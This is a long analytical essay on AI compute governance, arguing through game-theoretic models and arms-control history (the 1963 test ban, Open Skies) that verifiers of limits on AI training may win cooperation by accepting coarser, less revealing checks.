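# Limiting the Precision of Verification to Win Cooperation

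## What a verifier measures and what the inspected party stands to lose

Verification means checking whether a party keeps a rule, as weapons inspectors do at missile bases and chemical plants. In the past few years, researchers in a small field have studied how governments might verify limits on how companies build artificial intelligence, if governments agree to such limits. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

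Verification thorough enough to satisfy one side may reveal the other side's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons by agreement. The verifier can respond by accepting limits on what it can find out. This makes cheating harder to detect, but may secure an agreement that the other side would otherwise have refused.

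Suppose an inspector visits a data centre to learn whether its owner carried out a forbidden training run there. A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of text, images or other data into an AI model. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to input, and anyone who copies the weights and knows how to run them has the model. Compute means both the hardware that does the arithmetic and the amount of arithmetic it does. The chips used for training can also run a finished model for its users, which is called inference, so busy chips alone are not enough to show that a training run took place.

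*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through the example of a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. To tell whether a run stayed below that threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they connect, how busy they were, what passed over the network and what the workload was. The monitor could also use the answers to work out things it doesn't need to know to judge whether the run broke the treaty, including how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites serve national security, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

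The verifier is the party that checks whether the other side keeps the rule. The inspected party is the state, firm or person under examination, whose consent or help the check needs; computer scientists usually say "prover". The compliance claim is the statement the check should confirm, such as "no undeclared training run took place here". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), a post about the work of the engineering firm Amodo and others, gives another example, that certain chips do only inference and no training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from a broad goal to "concrete, checkable claims" as a task in its own right. Collateral information is whatever a check reveals beyond whether the compliance claim is true, so nobody can identify it until the claim is fixed. Leakage is the amount of collateral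 information that reaches the verifier. Participation means both agreeing to undergo the check and cooperating honestly afterwards.

Verifiers still have a good reason to want detail, because many compliance claims are negative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains that these claims are hard to verify because a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration proves that it lacks one. Verifiers usually work around this by accounting for how chips are used. A country has a finite stock of chips, so the more of their working time the declared jobs explain, the less remains for a hidden run. Each extra figure the inspected party provides improves this accounting.

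### Ways to lower precision

Precision is how finely a check distinguishes one state of affairs from another, in size, time, place or identity. A coarse check is one whose precision the parties have lowered on purpose. Imagine a laboratory that trained a model on 18,400 chips between 3 March and 9 June, using 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Seven devices would keep some of this from the verifier:

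| Device | What reaches the verifier |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether the run passed 10²⁶ operations (it did not) |
| Range | The run took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations |
| Resolution limit | Hourly average power, too slow to show single training steps |
| Added noise | The chip count plus or minus a random number of up to 2,000 |
| Aggregation | One total for all the company's data centres |
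| Sampling | The records of 50 computing jobs out of 10,000, picked at random |
| Delay | The full logs, six months after the run ended |

Each method has a weakness. A threshold gives an evader a reason to split one large project into a thousand small jobs, which Harack and colleagues would counter by testing some of the small jobs at random. Repeated readings reduce the noise, and the average of a hundred independent readings has a tenth of the error of a single one, so noise protects the chip count only if the parties also limit the number of readings. Daley points out that a sequence of aggregate reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Delay protects current work, but a verifier who hears of a run after the owner has trained and copied the model can no longer prevent it.

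A small random sample can expose false records even in a large archive. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random draws hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the total number of records hardly matters when the archive is large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 draws, which have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. If the owner falsifies only one record in a million, the same number of draws succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Sampling therefore suits violations that leave many traces, as a training run of several months should.

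A threshold can also be chosen deliberately to exempt some parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) restricts its proposals to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This spares smaller firms and owners of consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues concede that the restriction has a drawback, because a leading model might be dangerous even when deployed on a small scale.

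### Measuring less and learning less

A meter that records only hourly power collects little information that could be stolen. Another system could measure nearly everything but release almost none of it to the verifier. The verifier may learn equally little from either, but a breach of the second could expose much more.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues belongs to the second sort. Devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world copy all the traffic and compute hashes from it. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the code, and in practice nobody can work out the data from the code or find different data that give the same code. Handing over the hash, which is called a hash commitment, therefore fixes what the data were without revealing them. The owner keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some of the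 hashes, the owner has to produce the data behind them, and a secure facility checks those data without showing them to the verifier. The hashes stop the owner from rewriting the evidence between the event and the check, but they do not alone establish that anyone kept a rule. The scheme also targets results leaving the building, so it does not directly stop a hidden computation inside.

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. It is based on the interactive proof, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes as an exchange of messages in which an honest prover with a true claim very probably succeeds and a dishonest prover with a false claim has only a small chance of succeeding. In principle, a laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed record describes a run of fewer than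 10²⁶ operations without revealing its code, data or weights. The tools are not ready for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026) estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add less than a tenth to the cost of training.

Fine measurement with a narrow output has an advantage over a blunt instrument because it preserves evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), a working draft on checks between rival states, makes this its main principle: "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". If the rules change or someone invents a better test, the verifier can re-examine old records for details that a blunt instrument would not have captured.

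The drawback is that the equipment now holds the secret, and the owner has to trust that it stays there. Nuclear inspectors know this problem from information barriers, which take a detailed secret measurement and release only an agreed result. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) responds by restricting the information within the measuring chain, with no programmable part in the signal path.

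One-bit answers can still reveal a lot if the verifier can ask many questions. A verifier that can choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible run sizes with every answer, so ten answers would narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that someone can also leak one bit to the verifier each time they deliberately trigger a fault, and proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

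### Four premises and the evidence for them

The case for a coarse check rests on four premises:

1. Finer checks reveal more of the inspected party's secrets.
2. Parties that expect this refuse the check or obstruct it.
3. A coarser check still catches the violations that matter.
4. The inspected party can confirm that the verifier really is limited.

If either of the first two is false, the verifier gives up detection ability for nothing. If the third is false, it gets an agreement of little value. The fourth is easy to overlook, but it matters because an inspected party that cannot confirm the limit has good reason to treat a coarse check as a fine one. Formal models can show what follows if all four hold, but not whether any of them does.

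The most direct evidence of exposure comes from experiments in which engineers record a physical trace of computing, such as a chip's power draw, and see how much of the workload they can reconstruct from it. These experiments measure how much information leaks, but not how much the leak harms the owner, because only the owner knows which of the recovered facts were worth hiding. More precise checks don't always expose more. Harack and colleagues observe that there may be no trade-off when a check reveals nothing extraneous, or when foreign intelligence services already know whatever it would reveal. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier.

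Most of the evidence about why parties refuse inspection comes from the treaty record. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results in trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

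History of this kind can show that governments refused and, where the archives are good, what reasons they gave in private. Separating those reasons is harder, since a state that plans to cheat will also plead secrecy. Daley recalls that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention broke down over biodefence and export controls as well as commercial confidentiality. Survey experiments can isolate the secrecy motive by varying only the precision of a question, though the people who answer them are not guarding a weapons programme. Industry reporting concerns firms with real trade secrets, but firms that choose to withhold figures may differ from the rest in other ways.

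Some researchers doubt that refusal has to remain an obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that more access, including physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technical tools that do not yet exist, if the political will exists. This is close to the opposite of limiting precision to win cooperation, because it assumes that governments will accept exposure if they are frightened enough.

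**Detection.** Experiments on AI chips can test whether training can still be distinguished from inference in a blurred reading. They have to count both the violations a check misses and how often it flags compliant conduct (its false-alarm rate). Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to distinguish small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more pessimistic and expects totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, to provide too little information about compliance with most of the rules governments would want. It also warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating.

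Laboratory tests can establish error rates only for the workloads tried, and an evader who knows the tests will use others. Tests also cannot determine which violations matter. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Seismology did not determine either number. How large a hidden training run the verifier must be able to catch, and how soon, is also a matter of judgement. The threshold will need revising as algorithms improve, because a run below it could then produce a model it was meant to prevent.

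A limit on what the verifier can learn is binding if the inspected party can confirm for itself that the limit holds. A promise of discretion does not meet this standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to take every precaution to protect the industrial secrets it comes across, but an inspected state must largely trust the agency to do so. The draft's own technical body would offer even less assurance, because it would pass everything it receives to the United States unfiltered.

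Machines may be better than people at retaining only what an inspection requires. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program in full and check that it retains only what it needs. Cankaya and colleagues apply the idea to the optical fibre that carries hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter gives the owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is sent. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability" and regards it as conjecture whether monitoring of AI compute could meet it against a hostile state.

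Instrument trials, system designs and audit reports all provide evidence on this, but the evidence is limited because the people involved mostly wanted the arrangement to work. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code that each could inspect, using data that each kept private. Such demonstrations depend on technologies like confidential computing, a set of chip features that shield data during processing. Industry built those features for commercial use, and Harack would not count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

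## Models of when less precise monitoring makes agreement possible

A verifier would never gain by knowing less if nobody else reacted to what it knew. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s for a person deciding alone, and Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, set out the result. Let *k* be the fact in question, such as the size of a training run. A source of information produces each signal *s* with a probability π(*s*|*k*) that depends on *k*. Whoever receives the signals can garble them, which means swapping each *s* for some *s*′ drawn at random with fixed odds *Q*(*s*′|*s*). The garbled source has the probabilities

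π′(*s*′|*k*) = Σ π(*s*|*k*) *Q*(*s*′|*s*), summed over all *s*.

Blackwell showed that source I serves at least as well as source J in every possible decision exactly when garbling I can reproduce J.

A coarse check derived from a finer reading is a garbling of it. A verifier who knows that a laboratory used 18,400 chips can work out which range that count falls in or whether it passes a threshold, or can add random noise to it. Any plan that works with the coarser result therefore also works with the exact count, but the exact count cannot be recovered from the coarser result. Many pairs of checks cannot be ranked this way. For example, neither an exact chip count nor a random sample of job records can reproduce the other, and which is better depends on what the verifier has to decide.

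The result breaks down when other people act on what they expect the verifier to learn. Lehrer and Rosenberg credit Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, with observing that a player may prefer not to receive information because the other players would know about it. Neyman objects to the usual comparison of two separate games. He puts both situations inside one larger game and shows that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium, where each side's plan is the best reply to the other's. Extra monitoring can therefore hurt the verifier only if the inspected party believes it is happening.

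Extra information can help or hurt almost any combination of players. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which it helps everyone, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. But in a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, more information never hurts its recipient, provided both sides start with the same beliefs. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a class of games in which a single outcome is best for everybody and all players benefit from knowing more. A case for coarse checks has to come from games between these two extremes, where both sides would gain from a deal but each could also exploit the other.

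### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a check catches a violation with probability *p*, and the inspected party agrees to the check with probability 1 − *p*². Nobody has measured such a curve; it only illustrates the idea that parties tolerate a vague check and refuse a perfect one. The chance that the party agrees and the check catches a violation is *p*(1 − *p*²).

| Detection if checked, *p* | Chance of participation | Expected detection |
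|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.273 |
| 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.385 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of *p* − *p*³ is 1 − 3*p*², which reaches zero at *p* = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Above that value, increasing precision loses more through refusals than it adds through detection.

The precision at which expected detection peaks depends heavily on how strongly precision deters participation. If participation is 1 − *ap*² and *a* is below one third, expected detection rises all the way to *p* = 1. In this family of curves, a verifier should therefore ask for full precision whenever more than two thirds of parties would accept it. The verifier also has no reason to reduce precision if every honest party accepts a perfect check and only cheats refuse, because a refusal then identifies the cheat.

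Repeating the check seems to get around the problem. Five independent checks, each with a 0.3 chance of success, catch a violation with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If the inspected party still agrees with probability 0.91, as it would for one such check, expected detection is 0.76, about twice the maximum for a single check.

That figure assumes that the violation lasts through all five looks and that the looks fail independently. A disguise that defeats a power meter one day will probably defeat it the next, and if the looks always fail together, five detect no more than one. The calculation also assumes that the inspected party judges each look separately. A party that reacts to the combined detection rate of 0.83 agrees with probability 0.31, and expected detection drops to 0.26, slightly worse than with a single look. Leakage that builds up over repeated checks would push the party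 towards judging the looks together.

### A lower and an upper bound on openness

The illustration simply assumes that precision drives parties away. Coe and Vaynman derive the refusal from what each side stands to gain or lose. Their verifier and inspected party are two states dividing up some disputed goods worth 1 per period, and they play over an unlimited number of periods:

1. The verifier either takes a costly action (war, sanctions, an arms build-up of its own), which ends the game, or offers a division of the goods.
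2. The inspected party opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection ends the game in conflict.
3. After accepting, the inspected party decides whether to spend *k* on an attempt to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes public at once.
4. If an attempt failed, the verifier detects it with probability τ before the next period. Openness raises τ. The signal never accuses a party that made no attempt.

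Both sides discount each later period by a factor δ, which is below 1, so the goods are worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The conditions for a deal need a few more quantities, given here in simplified notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | The inspected party's payoff once it has armed |
| *X*, *Y* | What the verifier and the inspected party get without a deal |
| *S* | What a deal saves, 1/(1 − δ) − *X* − *Y* |
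| *F*(τ) | The verifier's payoff from conflict while the other side is open at level τ |

Without a deal, the inspected party stays closed and tries to arm, and the verifier either fights or puts up with the arming. In Coe and Vaynman's proof, the inspected party stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, which would lead the verifier to offer it less or attack. The verifier already knows about the arming, so staying closed does not hide it.

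A deal saves the cost of arming or fighting, and the verifier can share the saving as a reward for restraint. If spies and satellites suffice, the inspected party can remain closed. Such a closed deal exists if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *Y*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of arming times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the largest reward the verifier can withdraw, times the chance that it finds out about the attempt. The verifier finds out if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and monitoring detects it. Solving for τ gives the transparency requirement, the minimum quality of monitoring required.

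Suppose δ = 0.9, so the goods are worth 10, with *k* = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *N* = 7. Suppose also that conflict is worth 4 to the verifier and 3 to the inspected party before openness or new arms change the balance. Without a deal, the verifier tolerates the arming and offers the inspected party the equivalent of 3. The attempts to arm waste an expected 0.53, so *S* = 0.53. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.26, and the inequality holds once τ reaches about 0.50. If arming brought the inspected party only 6 instead of 7, a detection rate of 0.29 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman make the same point when they argue that a proficient state limited to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one limited to none, because successful cheating changes less.

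If unilateral means fall short, the inspected party has to open up. An open deal must meet the same kind of no-cheating condition, now with the higher τ. The punishment also changes if openness has made conflict so attractive that the verifier would rather fight a cheat than return to life without a deal. There is a further condition:

1 + δ*F*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*Y*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The condition compares the total value of the goods with what the two sides could get by walking away. The verifier could use what it has learned to fight, which would yield *F*(τ). The inspected party could shut the inspectors out and openly start arming. If these alternatives are together worth more than the goods, no division satisfies both sides. Since *F* rises with τ, the condition puts an upper limit on openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

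In the worked case, the limit is *F*(τ) ≤ 6.71. A deal exists if inspections that catch half of all attempts raise the verifier's value of conflict from 4 to 5, but not if they raise it to 6.8 and leave the inspected party's value at 3. In the second case, any inspection mild enough to be safe for the inspected party is too weak to reassure the verifier.

In this model, a less precise check helps when the bounds have not crossed and a proposed inspection lies above the upper one. Lowering the precision brings the inspection into the workable range while still deterring cheating. Once the bounds have crossed, making the same instrument less precise doesn't help, and the parties need one that exposes less for each unit of detection. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing, some deal would always be available however strong the temptation to cheat, and τ would never have to be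 perfect.

How close the bounds are depends on what is being limited and what surrounds it. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing fissile material to be easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while weapons work could take place at many military bases and be mistaken for ordinary explosives testing. Limits on AI training resemble both bans. Large data centres are few and hard to hide, but the same chips are also used for permitted work, and the building that would hold evidence of a violation also holds the owner's most valuable secrets.

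An agreement between the United States and China would presumably bind both countries, so each would inspect and be inspected. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to this case and find that a single surplus must outweigh both states' temptations to cheat. If both stay closed, δ*S* must be at least the sum of (δλ*G* − *k*)/(λ + τ(1 − λ)) over the two states, with λ, τ, *k* and the gain from arming *G* measured separately for each. Opening one state to inspection eases the worry about its cheating but gives its rival more to exploit. The deal fails if this trade-off is too severe for either state.

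### How far the assumptions hold

The signal in the model can miss violations but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest false-alarm rate would not change the results much, but that a higher one would make deals harder to sustain because states could be punished even when they comply. If checks are frequent, the rate per check has to be very low. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a fully compliant state has only a 55% chance of going five years without an accusation.

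Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, gives a small model of the cost of false alarms. Suppose keeping the rule costs *c*, a violation triggers an alarm with probability *q*₀, and honest conduct triggers one with probability *q*₁. To deter violations, the penalty must be at least *c*/(*q*₀ − *q*₁), and a party that keeps the rule then loses *cq*₁/(*q*₀ − *q*₁) on average through undeserved penalties. A sensitive test that flags 90% of violations and 20% of honest conduct needs a penalty of 1.4*c*, while a blunt one that flags 50% and 1% needs 2.0*c*, but honest parties lose 14 times as much under the sensitive test. This favours coarse checks that use a generous threshold and counts against those that add noise, if the noise makes honest conduct look suspicious.

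Openness in the model is all or nothing. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that bargaining over the degree of openness could not produce a deal where no degree would work. That is fair for explaining why states so often fail to agree, but the model leaves out much of what a designer of checks would want to know. It has a single parameter, τ, and exposure rises with it, but a meter on the power supply and a sealed device that examines code might have the same detection rate and expose very different things.

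The model's assumptions about secrets fit AI less well. In the model, an inspected party can end inspections and recover its old position in a conflict. A military base can do something similar by changing its guard rotas, but nobody can take back model weights or a training method from a rival who has seen them. The model also assumes that exposure does no harm unless the two sides fight, whereas a laboratory loses money from a leaked trade secret even while everyone keeps the agreement. In the worked case, a deal saves a total of 0.53, so a leak that destroyed more value than that would leave nothing to share. If the verifier gained exactly what the owner lost, it could in theory pay compensation, but it would also have a motive to look harder.

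In the model, both sides also know every parameter, and the only uncertainty is whether the inspected party has secretly tried to arm. In practice, a data-centre owner may have no idea what a hostile intelligence agency could extract from a power trace. An owner who assumes the worst will set the upper bound lower than the true leakage warrants.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

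Information from a check can do harm even if everyone accepts the check and keeps the agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows the team down, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety. They found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

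In a two-team version of the model, each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, safety runs from 0 to 1, and each team cares only about winning without a disaster. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own skill, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that skill, and the average risk is 1/3. If both skill levels are public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, and the average risk is 5/12. In that case, the risk is 90% when the lead is 0.1 and zero when the lead is 1 or more.

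Making both teams' skill levels public can also lower the risk. If skill ranges only from 0 to 1 and each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the average risk in the safest equilibrium is 0.42 when both levels are public and 0.56 when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also treat rivals' knowledge of each other's progress as something that can raise the risk. The practical worry for a verifier is a close race. If the rule only concerns whether a run passed a limit, a check that reports how far the run got may reveal to the other side that it can catch up by cutting corners.

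### Threats that ignorance makes credible

Economists have found another reason for a principal, who wants something done, to learn less about the agent who does it. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to threats, and so weaken the agent's incentives. The agent knows beforehand that a principal who can investigate a bad result will accept a good excuse for it, whereas one who cannot investigate has to act on the result.

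Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory loses 2 units by keeping careful records, which cuts the chance of a gap in its logs from 50% to 10%. The verifier threatens to end the agreement over any gap, and the laboratory would lose 10 units if it did. The laboratory's average loss is then 5 if it is careless and 3 if it is careful, so it takes care. Now suppose the verifier investigates, finds that 80% of gaps are innocent accidents, and forgives those because it values the agreement too. The average loss falls to 1 for carelessness and 2.2 for care. The laboratory therefore stops keeping careful records, and it could hide a deliberate gap among many more accidental ones.

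The mechanism depends on the principal being unable to bind itself. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, recalls Bengt Holmström's earlier result that more information about the agent never hurts the principal if the parties can write an enforceable contract on everything observable. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) show that more observable facts can only improve a contract that the parties are committed not to reopen, but may do harm if the parties can reopen it. Sovereign states can always reopen a treaty, so making more facts observable may harm their agreements.

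*Fishing for Excuses and Performance Evaluation* (Larmande and Ponssard, 2014) studies a principal who can commit in advance to a policy on excuses. If the contract can set separate rewards for each kind of evidence, the principal should give credit for an excuse whenever it is a better sign of honest effort than a bad result alone. This depends on how much time the agent must take from real work to document the excuse. In verification, the verifier should consider a laboratory's explanation for an odd reading if compliant laboratories can easily produce the proof, but should disregard explanations if a cheating laboratory with spare time can produce better documentation.

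The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. In Prat's example, an adviser must identify which of two equally likely states holds. Half of advisers are able, meaning they always recognise state 1 but can only guess in state 0. The rest guess in both states. A principal who sees only whether the advice was right gets honest advice, which is correct 5/8 of the time. If the principal also sees the advice itself, the adviser always wants to say "1", because an able adviser would say it more often, and the success rate falls to 1/2. Prat finds that observing consequences, however, is beneficial. A laboratory under close observation may likewise follow the procedure that looks responsible and ignore what its own engineers know.

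Reading a measure closely also gives the inspected party more reason to fake it. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models a principal who learns about an agent from a noisy measure that the agent can secretly manipulate at a cost. Too much transparency can inhibit the principal's learning because it changes how much manipulation the agent finds worthwhile. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows. These models concern employees and firms, so they are only analogies for treaties, but they show that a verifier can gain from knowing less even when the inspected party has already agreed to the check.

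### Why a promise not to look is weak

A verifier could try to get the benefits of a coarse check by installing a precise one and promising to read only a blurred version of its output. Using the earlier illustration, suppose the equipment can catch 95% of violations, but the verifier promises to use only enough detail to catch 58%. If the inspected party believes the promise, it agrees with probability 0.66, and expected detection is 0.385.

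Once the inspected party has agreed and the equipment is in place, the verifier faces the kind of decision Blackwell studied, in which more detail can only improve its own choices. Neyman's argument removes the remaining reason not to look, because looking in secret doesn't change what the other side believes. By looking, the verifier raises expected detection to 0.63 and also collects the secrets. The inspected party can work this out before it agrees, so it treats the check as a 95% check and agrees with probability 0.10. Expected detection is then 0.09, even if the verifier fully intended to keep its word.

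Repeated dealings can make a verifier's promise not to look credible, but only if the inspected party can detect enough violations. The verifier will keep the promise if the gain from looking is smaller than the chance of being caught times the resulting loss. If looking is worth 10 to the verifier and it would lose 50 if the agreement collapsed, the inspected party must be able to catch at least one secret look in five. It therefore needs a way to monitor the verifier, which may be difficult because reading a stored copy of data leaves less trace than building missiles.

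The same difficulty arises in the economic models. In Zhu's model, a principal privately monitors an agent's effort. Adding a stream of very noisy data to a good monitoring system leads the agent to exert no effort. The principal would be better off committing to ignore the noisy data, but nobody can check that commitment, and afterwards the principal can extract more work by using the data. Laffont and Tirole (1988) likewise assume that a regulator cannot commit to ignoring what a firm's costs revealed in one period when it sets the terms for the next. An AI company might similarly fear that proving it can comply cheaply will bring a tighter limit next year.

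Zhu also finds that taking fewer samples improves matters, because the principal never obtains the fine detail, but that recording continuously and reviewing the results only occasionally makes matters worse, because the principal eventually gets all the detail. Proposals to record everything in a data centre and audit a random part later therefore avoid this problem only if the records stay with the owner and the verifier never receives the parts it did not draw. Zhu's conclusion also depends on only the principal knowing what the monitoring found, so letting both sides see the results would weaken it.

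Noise can substitute for a commitment that a party is unable to make. *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023) models a firm that wants to invest only in its better managers' projects but cannot keep to that rule when a precise signal makes a middling manager's project look likely to succeed. A noisier signal is less useful to the firm, which gives the firm less reason to break its rule. A power meter too slow to reveal a training method works the same way because its owner has nothing to gain by studying the readings more closely.

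A good reputation may not be enough either. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (Li 2026) considers a principal who may go back on a contract and who alone knows how strong the temptation is. Under a standard rule for how people interpret unexpected offers, every principal behaves and earns as if everyone knew it to be the least committed type. Only measures that improve the worst case have any value. If this carries over to verification, a government gains nothing from trustworthiness the other side cannot observe, but a device that limits what even the least trustworthy verifier could learn would help all verifiers. Grading verifiers by reliability would help less, since Li finds that when borrowers are sorted into rating bands, each gets terms suited to the least committed borrower in its band.

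Coe and Vaynman's inequalities express the same case. In their model, a deal fails because the verifier cannot commit to not exploiting what openness reveals. A binding limit would keep *F*(τ) near its closed value while τ stayed high, so a workable level of monitoring would always exist. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the state complied. They note that the inspected state must still trust that its adversary has not penetrated the third party, and the verifier must trust the third party to report what it finds.

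A binding limit leaves the verifier unable to look more closely when a reading is ambiguous. If the coarse check raises an alarm, the verifier has to punish or forgive on poor evidence, and Zhu's arithmetic shows how quickly the losses from undeserved punishment grow. The parties could agree in advance that an alarm would trigger a second, finer check with its own binding limit. But the inspected party would then have to consider how often that check would happen and whether the verifier could set off the alarm on purpose.

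## The treaty record: limits on inspections, images and yield measurements

In the 1963 talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismometers could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. As Daley points out, each visit would have provided some assurance but also an opportunity to spy.

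The two sides never resolved their disagreement. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, the only tests that required inspectors. They reached agreement by limiting the ban to what each could verify from outside the other's territory. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have made detection close to certain, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 70 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random. Seven visits have a 42% chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and three visits have a 20% chance. Inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Whether a 20% chance is enough to deter a government from testing depends on how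 much it fears being caught.

### Open Skies

The states that negotiated the Open Skies treaty bargained directly over how detailed their images of one another's territory could be. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the two superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air, but the Soviet Union refused. President Bush revived the idea in 1989 for all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, who signed a treaty in March 1992. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory to reassure governments that nobody is preparing an attack, but it does not limit weapons.

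The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate, and sets a limit for each type of sensor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) records who wanted the limits and why:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Positions in the talks |
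|---|---|---|
| Optical and video cameras | 30 cm | NATO proposed a standard that would distinguish a tank from a truck, and everyone accepted it |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | NATO wanted 30 cm; the Soviet Union thought that would help an attacker plan |
| Radar | 3 m | The Soviet Union at first wanted no radar, then 10 m; the United States did not want to export anything sharper than 3 m |

The negotiators based the optical limit on what they wanted to learn from the pictures. The Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of the area covered by a 1990 treaty on conventional forces, and many European states wanted to count armoured vehicles east of the Urals. To do that, they had to recognise a tank but did not need to know its model or equipment.

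The limits came from export controls as well as from secrecy on the ground. The East European states insisted that every member have access to equally good sensors, but the West restricted exports of its best ones, so no member could fly better sensors than the export rules allowed. An American defence agency then had to develop a dependable radar with a resolution of only three metres. Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty would allow, but they objected to giving such pictures to all the other members. A limit on precision can protect a secret from some parties even when the main rival already has it.

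Pictures taken at the treaty's resolution limit still let analysts identify the model of an aircraft, but only the general type of a vehicle. UNIDIR's *Open Skies*, a book from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that the members later adopted a different way of measuring resolution, under which the 30 cm limit for cameras corresponds to about 60 cm by the traditional definition. According to a table reproduced in the book, analysts can detect a vehicle at 1.5 m, identify its general type at 60 cm and its model at 30 cm, and describe its parts at 6 cm. For aircraft, 1 m is enough to identify the model.

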